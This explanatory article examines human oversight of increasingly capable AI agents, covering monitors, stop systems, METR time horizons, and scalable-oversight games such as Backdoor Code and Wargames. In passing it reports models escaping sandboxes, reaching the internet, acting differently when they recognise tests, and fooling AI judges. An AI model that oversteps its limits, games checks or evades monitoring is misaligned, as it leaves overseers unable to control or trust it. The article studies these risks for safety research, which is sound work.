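# Human oversight of increasingly capable AI models, and what weak supervision exposes in digital systems

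## What human oversight of an AI model consists of

Human oversight of an AI model is people's ability to see what the model does, judge it, and correct or stop it. The model is a program that a developer trains on large amounts of data to write text and computer code, answer questions and work through problems. In a University of Oxford (2026) podcast, Johann Laux gave the example of a radiologist who checks an AI system's recommendation, and described the job as watching what the system does and intervening. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence what the system does, and describes its main purpose as reducing risk. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European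 Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of such a system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

With a chatbot, oversight can amount to reading the answer before using it. An agent is harder to supervise because it is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or access to files, to work through many steps by itself. For example, the engineer in charge of a furniture retailer's online shop might ask an agent, in a sentence or two, to update the shop's software. The agent would read the code, find outdated components, download newer ones, rewrite whatever no longer fits, run tests and put the new version online. That could take several hundred actions over an afternoon, and the engineer, who has other work to do, may not have time to check them all.

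Even a routine job like this has security risks. The old software probably contains vulnerabilities, flaws that someone could use to gain access or cause harm. To reach the shop's server, the agent needs login credentials, meaning passwords or digital keys, which work for anyone who has them, including a thief. And because the agent installs components that strangers wrote, the shop is open to a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software that the victims trust and install.

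### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the retailer first uses the model in the last of these stages. An account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four protections that the company combines at each stage. The first is alignment, the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend, including within the limits they set. The second is the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The third is filters, which block dangerous requests and actions. The fourth is monitors, which are people or programs that watch a model's actions or reasoning and flag or block some of them. If one protection fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone.

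Much of an agent's training consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and software rewards the successful attempts. A model that will later update online shops practises on a huge number of coding exercises, and nobody reviews each attempt. OpenAI gives this as one reason for strict controls at the research stage, according to 日本時事新聞. Another reason is scale, as the company once set 10,000 agents to work together on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem. OpenAI holds that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm at this stage, so it relies on sandboxes and monitors, and trains its most advanced models without an internet connection.

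During training, people make decisions about the run as a whole, including which tasks to use, what the model can access, and whether to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

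Developers also run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The retailer would want to know whether the model can break into a shop like this one, and whether it would ever do so unasked. Testers who want to measure ability often switch off the cyber safeguards, the filters that stop a released model from helping with or carrying out attacks. With the filters on, a model that declines to look for flaws in the shop's software may be incapable of finding them, or a filter may have blocked it. The developer needs to know which, since filters can fail and thieves can copy a model without them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may also not have completed its safety and alignment training. Testing this way means running a very capable model with few filters, so the sandbox and the monitors have to compensate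 for the missing protections.

Next, the developer's own staff use the model for real work. At OpenAI, this gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which the company treats as a major change in risk. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions, and turns on the same filters against cyber misuse that will apply to public users. Staff use can reveal failures that tests miss, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes for a model built for very long tasks. After limited internal use exposed such failures, the company paused access, used them to build new evaluations and a new monitor, and then restored access for some staff.

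Once a model is released, a much larger and more varied group of people uses it, and some of them want to do harm. OpenAI has outside testers examine its most capable models, publishes the results of its own evaluations, and searches across accounts for signs of misuse after release. But no one at the developer knows what the furniture retailer wanted from its update, so much of the oversight of that job now falls to the retailer's engineer.

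### Where the engineer can intervene

A person's first chance to oversee an agent is in wording the task. "Update the shop" leaves open whether the agent may take the site offline for an hour or access the customer database. An unsanctioned action is one an agent takes outside the task and limits that people gave it, so it is hard to recognise if nobody stated the limits. Stating them helps, but guarantees little. During one internal test, OpenAI told its long-running model to post its results only to Slack. The public benchmark the model was working on had instructions for participants to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got out of its sandbox to do so.

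Limiting the agent's access works even if the agent misreads an instruction. If the engineer supplies credentials only for a test copy of the shop, the agent cannot delete real customers' orders, whether or not anyone is watching. Limiting access would not catch a component that someone had tampered with before the agent downloaded it from a permitted source. The limits also have to be loosened eventually, because the new version has to go live.

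She can require the agent to get her approval at that moment. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers to sort an agent's actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit consent. For the shop, reading code would belong in the lowest tier, installing a component on the test copy perhaps in the middle one, and replacing the live site certainly in the highest. AWS also warns against approval systems with no time limit or fallback, because the agent stalls indefinitely when no reviewer is available.

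Approval works only if the person reads what she approves. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users approve without reading. In a more telling experiment by the company, a research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check. The testers were also not protecting their own code, and engineers who were might well do better. Users reject 39% of the plans that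 Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people look harder at a few large questions than at hundreds of small ones. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

Approving actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from their sequence. Suppose the agent copies a settings file, opens a connection to an outside service and sends a small package of data. Each step is ordinary in a software update, but together they may have leaked the shop's credentials. Monitoring the whole run can catch this. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. When the company replayed a small set of sessions that had previously gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company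 judged everything they missed to be of low severity. People seem to move towards this kind of supervision as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users let more actions through automatically than beginners did, but also interrupted the agent more often.

After the run, the engineer can read the transcript, the stored record of the agent's messages, reasoning and actions. It usually includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If the agent deleted a test that kept failing, the deletion would be one small edit among several hundred actions, but the chain of thought may give the reason for it in plain English. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI research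 body, names four places where an overseer can look: the model's internal computations, its chain of thought, its actions, and the messages that agents exchange. The institute's longer report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), rates the chain of thought as the most informative of these at present. Actions alone provide a baseline, which is good enough when an act is obviously harmful. The engineer can repair the shop after reading the transcript the next morning, but by then customers may have been using the faulty version all night.

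Finally, she can stop the agent. OpenAI built a central system for stopping its research jobs, and according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a monitoring program flags a job and sends its identification number to Control Room, and the job's next request for model output fails. If Control Room itself breaks down, all such requests fail until it is back. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. An agent that halts midway through replacing the shop's software could leave the site taking payments but losing orders, which is presumably why Article 14 requires that a system come to a halt "in a safe state".

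### Seeing, judging and acting in time

Not all writers define "oversight" the same way. For Taylor, it is "the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties". Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer must do more than observe. She needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it, control over her own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. It helps to distinguish between seeing a problem, judging it and acting on it in time, because any of these can fail while the others work.

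The engineer can't see all of the work if the agent passes part of the update to a second agent whose messages nobody stores. Even if she is an expert and has a working stop button, she then has no reason to press it.

Judging fails when the overseer can see everything she needs and still draws the wrong conclusion. For example, the agent presents 4,000 changed lines of code, and she approves them all even though one weakens the way the shop checks passwords. Anthropic's testers were in a similar position. They could see the dangerous command and could have refused it. One cause, named in Article 14, is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Lack of skill and fatigue are others.

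Acting fails when the engineer sees the agent deleting the order history, knows at once that this is wrong, but reaches the stop button only after the last record is gone. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, though with less damage. An agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes a failure to the company's "kill switch" in its headline. Faster detection could have saved about 15 minutes at most, whereas stopping the job promptly once a person had begun checking would have saved more than two hours.

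Building a faster stop button is an engineering problem, and so, mostly, is keeping a fuller record, but good judgement is harder to supply. The furniture retailer's engineer can offer a useful opinion of the agent's work because she could do the whole update herself in a week. Some agents already do work that their supervisors could not, and do it faster than anyone can read. Researchers call the difference in ability between a model and its supervisor the capability gap, and some argue that supervision falls behind as the gap widens. Several incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 have made this a practical concern. Does each kind of oversight, from the wording of the task to the stop button, still work when the model is faster and more capable than the person in charge of it?

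## Why supervision may fall behind capability

The furniture retailer's engineer can supervise her agent because she understands the work and has time to look at some of it. The argument that this may not last has four premises:

1. Agents take on longer and harder tasks.
2. The volume of their work outgrows the attention that people can give it.
3. Judging some of the work takes skill that the people in charge lack.
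4. The features that let people read today's models, such as written reasoning, may disappear.

If these hold and supervision stays as it is, people will notice a shrinking share of agents' mistakes. This can happen even if not all four hold at once. An expert with a perfect transcript will still miss things if she has no time to read it, and even unlimited time won't help her read reasoning that the model never wrote down. The model doesn't need bad intentions to cause harm, either. If the agent weakens the shop's password check by mistake, a thief can get in just as easily as if it had done so on purpose.

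### Longer tasks

Most of the evidence on task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and times them. METR then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

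When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. That raises annual growth from a little over threefold to about tenfold. Even close observers have guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, that already seemed much too conservative to her.

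The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for models than a 2-minute one, so the early progress through that range was easier than it looked. The best models have been above that range since March 2025, and Fithian's curve is close to a straight line there, so this correction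 doesn't account for the recent pace.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and results that software can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes the projections, not METR's own measurements, but a 27-hour horizon still does not show that an agent can do 27 hours of ordinary office work. The premise that capability is growing still holds, since even OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October 2026, though far more slowly than the projections implied.

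The 50% success rate matters to a supervisor as much as the 27-hour time horizon. On tasks about as long as its horizon, a model fails about half the time, and some of the failed work will look finished. A task's length alone doesn't tell her whether the model has failed. GPT-5, in METR's example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

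### More work than people can read

Suppose the retailer's engineer runs five agents, and each does in a day what would take her three. Together they produce fifteen days of her work every day. If she can check work in a tenth of the time it would take her to do it, she needs a day and a half to check each day's output. She can review a sample instead, which will catch common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If she reads one update in twenty, chosen at random, and a single update is dangerous, she has a 5% chance of seeing it.

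There is less direct evidence for this premise than for task length. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem plainly produced more than any team could read. A researcher commenting on an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, an online AI library, said agents generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor them without using more AI (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

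Some problems don't show up even when a person reads a whole run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that warning signs may drift over time, appear only in aggregate or lie scattered across a system's components. An agent might loosen one small security setting in each of forty updates, each time for a reason that looks sensible. An engineer would have to compare the updates to notice.

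Older AI systems show what can happen when people must approve decisions quickly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that military officers approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified anyone. The paper attributes this to haste, lack of access to the underlying data, and institutions that reward speed over verification. Institutions can change those conditions. The retailer, for example, could hire a second engineer or run two agents instead of five, but it would lose some of the savings that made agents attractive. Whether supervision falls behind therefore depends on what organisations choose to pay for, as well as on what AI can do.

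### Work that supervisors cannot judge

On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, human experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly. According to the World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox*, the strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. If one of those experts supervised that model and their errors were independent, the model would be right on about eight out of nine of the questions that only one of them answered correctly. The expert would make the results worse if she overruled the model whenever they disagreed, and would add nothing if she never overruled it. To be useful, she would have to recognise the few disagreements in which she is right, and she can't do that from her own answer alone.

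A person who knows no physics can mark the model's GPQA answers because the test has an answer key. Most work has no key, and the evidence that models outperform experts on such work is weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On this evidence, METR's staff can still recognise when a model has designed a poor evaluation, as a supervisor needs to.

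They may not keep that advantage, partly because people learn to judge work by doing it. The World Economic Forum article raises the question of when a lawyer who spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, instead of writing her own, would lose her ability to sense a strategic omission. This loss of skill is plausible, but the article offers little direct evidence that it is happening. It also notes that Anthropic, whose data show heavy AI use in expert work, declines to predict that it will be widespread. Regular manual practice is a known remedy. Pilots have to fly without the autopilot regularly, and the retailer could have its engineer do one update in ten by hand.

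### What makes today's models readable

The last premise concerns the models themselves, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* examines it in detail. Taylor and four co-authors interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They identify more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. In each, future models may not provide something that oversight currently depends on. The report groups the evidence overseers use under five sources: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal computations, its memory, and training that makes it more honest.

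Evidence from behaviour is reliable only if a model acts in tests as it would in real use. It is already becoming less reliable, because the newest models increasingly recognise tests and adjust what they do. The experts disagree about how much developers can learn from honeypots, which are staged situations meant to bring out bad behaviour before release. They also disagree about whether it would be enough for developers to add controls that block or roll back suspicious actions during real use.

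Overseers can read a model's chain of thought only if the model reasons in text. Models often need to do so now, because writing out the steps helps them solve hard problems. That need could shrink as models become able to solve more problems without writing anything down. It could also vanish if developers adopt latent reasoning, a design in which the model reasons entirely inside its internal state. The institute judges that overseers would then lose one of their strongest sources of evidence, but the experts disagree on whether such designs will become standard.

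Memory may also become harder to supervise. Today's systems keep notes and exchange messages in text, which an engineer can open and read. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers that people can't interpret, or keep changing the model itself between sessions. In the second case, the model a shop uses in June would not be quite the same as the one its developer tested in March.

Two of the five sources might make up for losses elsewhere. Researchers can examine a model's internal computations, and developers have begun using simple versions of this in some products. The more advanced methods aren't ready for safety-critical use, and all of them depend on the model's internal representations staying intelligible to people. Developers can also train models to be honest and to admit what they have done. Most of that work is at an early stage, and the experts disagree about whether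 honesty learned in training would carry over to real use.

Taylor and colleagues rated the pathways for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The highest severity means substantial damage to a source of evidence with no clear fallback. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and don't extend to systems far beyond human ability. The report also doesn't address whether people could reliably train such systems. That question falls under scalable oversight, the study of methods meant to let a weaker supervisor, often helped by AI, judge a stronger model.

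The UK AI Security Institute finds that existing techniques "largely work well" for today's systems. Taylor, giving a personal view, calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thinks people can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad. The report adds that developers could probably have prevented some past failures with existing techniques. This is consistent with the warning about the future, but it makes an oversight failure today weak evidence that oversight has reached its limits, since the developer may not have used the techniques available.

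There are signs that AI models are writing out less of their reasoning. When OpenAI's o1 was still among the advanced models, more than 40 researchers from rival AI companies warned that readable reasoning could disappear, according to Quartz's *Scientists from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, and Meta warn*. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did. OpenAI told Axios that this was unintentional and that the model does not reason in a hidden layer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to keep getting harder to monitor.

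Developers have more control over this premise than over the other three, because only the company that builds the next model can decide whether it reasons in text. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep text-based reasoning and memory where possible, save enough records to reconstruct an incident, and leave the most informative signals out of training so that those signals remain an independent check. They also want developers to measure the properties that their safety arguments rely on. Few developers do so routinely, and an argument that depends on readable reasoning could stop being true without anyone noticing.

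### When checking is easier than doing

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people can often check work they could not have done. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, the mathematical study of shape. The model constructed "exotic" spheres. Each can be stretched continuously into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but never smoothly, so every way of matching the two has a kink. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

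In Lean, each step of a proof has to follow from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. A mathematician who could never have found the exotic spheres can therefore rely on the result. She has to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine closely, and confirm that the statement being proved, with its definitions and assumptions, expresses the conjecture's negation. She doesn't have to follow the argument or know how clever or honest its author was, so a wide capability gap does little harm in work of this kind.

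The furniture retailer has nothing as good. Its engineer can run tests on the updated shop, and a failed test is informative, but passing them all shows only that the shop does what the tests check. She could in principle demand a formal proof that the new code meets a specification. But someone would first have to write down everything the shop should and should never do, and the proof would not cover anything that person forgot.

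| Work | What software can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematical proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Making a program faster | Its speed, and its results on a set of tests | Whether it still behaves properly where no test looks |
| Updating the online shop | Some of its functions | New vulnerabilities, and whether the agent kept to its limits |
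| Drafting a contract | Little beyond form | Missing clauses, and how a court might read the rest |
| Choosing a research direction | Almost nothing until results arrive | Whether the question is worth years of work |

METR's experience shows how much automatic checks can miss. Its software scores the tasks, but its staff still look for runs in which a model got the score without doing the task as intended. Automated searches and people flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then examine. METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, so a careful person would evidently reject some work that passes the tests.

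Progress has been fastest in the areas that are easiest to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that both suit reinforcement learning because software can verify the answers. This is good news for supervision, because the widest capability gaps may open where people least need to understand the work. It also makes the argument's first premise less alarming, since METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

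Checking an agent's result, however, doesn't show how the agent got it. OpenAI's long-running model was working on a public benchmark, where results are comparatively easy to score, when it got out of its sandbox to post them. The company couldn't have learned of the escape from the score, even a perfect one. Overseers also need to know what the agent did, and for that they still rely on transcripts and monitors.

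### Help from better AI

A supervisor can use AI too, although the argument so far has treated her abilities as fixed while the model improves. The retailer's engineer could have a second model read all forty updates, compare them and show her the three that need attention. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that government agencies could similarly use AI to audit every decision another AI system makes, instead of a sample, and that for many of those decisions the realistic alternative is no review at all. Without AI review, most of what the retailer's agents do would surely go unreviewed too.

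This is a strong answer to the problem of volume, because the number of AI reviewers can grow with the number of AI workers. It is less convincing where the problem is judgement. If the second model reports that an update is safe, the engineer has two opinions she can't assess instead of one, and if the two models had similar training, they may miss the same flaws. The paper also warns that AI oversight may introduce errors and biases. A reviewer is more useful if it helps her check the update herself. For example, it might point to the line that weakens the password check and supply a short test that logs in with the wrong password. She can run the test in a minute, and if the login works, she knows something is wrong regardless of which model she trusts.

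A developer is in a harder position than the retailer. The engineer can choose a reviewer as capable as her agent, since both are on the market, but a company training its most capable model yet has only that model or weaker ones to review it. The reviewer is therefore either less capable than the model under review or likely to share its faults. Researchers have measured whether a weaker reviewer can do the job.

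Some forms of oversight, such as access limits and a stop button, don't require anyone to judge the agent's work, so they can be effective even when the agent is a much better programmer than the engineer supervising it. But access limits hold only as long as the agent can't find a flaw in the software that enforces them, and the most capable agents are increasingly good at finding flaws.

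## Experiments with weaker supervisors and stronger models

A developer that has to review its newest model with weaker ones would like to know how often the review will succeed. Other dangerous technologies have numerical safety targets. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note that the United States holds aircraft to a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour, and nuclear reactors to a risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Claims about scalable oversight had mostly been qualitative, so the four MIT researchers tried to quantify its success by having language models play games in which one model supervises and another tries to defeat the supervision.

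### Ratings and the chance of winning

The study borrows the Elo system, best known for rating chess players. Ratings go up with wins and down with losses, and only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If that difference is the gap, the weaker player's expected chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With no gap, 10^0 is 1, so each player's chance is one half. With a gap of 400 points, 10^1 is 10, so the weaker player's chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. That chance is 36% with a gap of 100 points and 1% with a gap of 800.

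A model can be capable in general but poor at catching a liar, so each model has a general rating and two ratings for each game, one as supervisor and one as opponent. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The researchers calculated the game ratings from matches between all pairs of models. The formula applies to the game ratings, and a 400-point gap in general ratings might correspond to a gap of 50 or 1,000 points in game ratings, depending on how much general ability helps each side.

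The researchers expected that relationship to have three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and getting slightly smarter doesn't help. Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points in the game. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows and more ability doesn't help, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

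To test this, they used a simple version of Nim, which mathematicians have solved completely. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying only 1 and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs competed. All three phases appeared, with ratings levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well, possibly because Arena votes partly measure what people like.

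A ceiling of this kind helps supervisors, because a supervisor who already plays perfectly does no worse against a smarter opponent. Checking a formal proof in Lean is close to this situation, much closer than the study's four oversight games are.

### Four oversight games

The percentages in the table are the researchers' estimates of how often supervision succeeds when the supervised model's general rating is 400 points above the supervisor's. The researchers assume that the supervisor may work through intermediate models if that helps.

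| Game | Supervisor | Supervised | The supervisor wins if | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One player who is secretly the Mafia | The villagers vote the Mafia player out in time | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge | Two debaters arguing opposite answers to a question | The judge picks the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A code auditor | A programmer trying to hide a fault in a program | The auditor flags the program, or the fault doesn't work | 10.0% |
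| Wargames | A monitor at a fictional AI company | The company's AI, which tries to escape | The AI is still contained after five turns | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Supervision fails roughly nine times in ten in the other three games, but a player who guesses almost never wins those, so Debate is not as far ahead as it appears.

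The trends are more encouraging than the success rates. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, the supervisors improved while their opponents stayed roughly level. If both sides keep getting smarter at the same rate, supervision in these games should become easier. That may not be enough, because Wargames still has the lowest success rate of the four games, presumably because its supervisors start from such a weak position.

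Backdoor Code was the only case in which the supervised side gained more from general ability than the supervisor did. Stronger models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, but the auditor was no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had written it. The trend therefore seems to reflect better programming more than better concealment. It may flatten once every model can write a working fault, but the trend among these models doesn't rule out a later model becoming better at concealment.

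### Chains of supervisors

Nested oversight divides a large gap in capability into smaller ones. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still, and so on up to the model people are worried about. The furniture retailer might use a small, well-understood model to vet a medium-sized one, and use that to vet the agent that updates the shop. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success.

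Suppose that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side, and that supervisors have a 300-point advantage. A supervisor then wins 85% of the time against an equally able opponent. Suppose also that the model to be supervised is 400 points stronger than the supervisor.

- In one step, the advantage covers 300 of the 400 points. The supervisor is still 100 points behind and has a 36% chance.
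- In two equal steps, each supervisor faces a model 200 points stronger and comes out 100 points ahead. Each step succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time.
- In four equal steps, each supervisor is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time. All four succeed only 33% of the time.

The first split helps because it replaces one step that the supervisor would probably lose with two that supervisors would probably win. Each further split improves the odds of each step by less, while adding another step that can fail. Even with very small steps, the success rate of each step cannot exceed 85%, the rate for a supervisor against an equally capable model. A chain of ten steps would succeed only 13% of the time.

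The same formula shows how much depends on the supervisor's advantage. These figures are also illustrations, again with a 400-point gap:

| Supervisor's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 33% | 13% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Adding steps to the chain makes oversight worse when the supervisor has no advantage, and even with a large advantage the best chain is slightly better than a single step. In both cases, a developer gains far more by finding a form of supervision that favours the supervisor than by adding steps. Engels and colleagues likewise recommend designing oversight so that supervisors start with an advantage and benefit more from added intelligence than the models they supervise.

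Even a 94% success rate is far below the standards for aircraft and reactors, and developers would have to succeed again with each new generation of models. At that rate, the chance of getting through eleven generations without a failure would be about 50%.

The researchers calculated results for these chains from single games and never ran a chain. Their calculation makes the big assumption that a model becomes a trustworthy supervisor once its own supervisor has won. Voting out the Mafia player shows that the villagers identified it, but doesn't make that player safe to put in charge of the next game. A developer that catches a model misbehaving still has to correct it, then confirm that the correction worked.

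Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement that higher accuracy produces. If two steps tend to succeed or fail together, both will succeed more often than multiplication suggests, so the calculated success rate may be too low. But a supervisor that tends to miss the same things as the model it supervises will also do worse at each step, and a longer chain of similar models can't fix that.

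### From games to real supervision

The 400-point figures are extrapolations. The 14 models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest observable gap was 274 points. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, which is far less capable than the models of late 2026. The estimates assume that the trends stay linear beyond the data, even though the study's own framework predicts that they eventually level off.

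The supervisors were also all models. People don't have Chatbot Arena ratings, so we can't look up how many points separate the retailer's engineer from her agent. She may be much worse than the agent at programming but much better at knowing what the shop's customers expect, and a single number for general ability wouldn't show that difference.

The games also don't closely resemble her job. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans and were in short programs, whereas a real update can affect many files. In Wargames, the AI only described what it would do, and a third model acting as narrator decided whether it had escaped. A model that can describe a convincing escape might not be able to carry it out.

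The researchers also told the supervised models to be hostile. A 10% success rate in Backdoor Code is therefore closer to an estimate of how often oversight would work if the retailer's agent were trying to cause harm. It doesn't mean that nine updates in ten are dangerous, since most of them probably involve no attempt to deceive anyone. Engels and colleagues suggest that, in more realistic games, their method could estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control, but that would also require the probability that the AI tries. On the other hand, a model told to play a villain may be a less determined opponent than one that training has made hostile, so the games could also be too easy for the overseer.

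The gap between supervisor and model may not be the right thing to measure. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics, rewarding them when an AI judge accepted their answers. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but the models got little or no better at solving new problems. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally harder to fool, but the size of a judge's lead over the model was a poor predictor of this. In one planned comparison, a model fooled the judge with the larger lead three and a half times sooner.

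If Wang's pattern holds more widely, developers should worry less about the gap and more about how good the judge is. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment barely tests supervisors weaker than the models they oversee.

### Newer experiments with debate

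Much of the later research has been on debate. Researchers proposed it in 2018, hoping that a judge who could not answer a question alone could still recognise the better argument when two strong models attacked each other's claims. Engels and colleagues found that judges performed better as their general ability increased, while debaters did not, but they didn't test whether a judge does better with a debate than without one.

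Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge if a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles are correct. The stronger model argued for its answer, and in some rounds an equally capable critic also gave its view. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

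The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of simply accepting it. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

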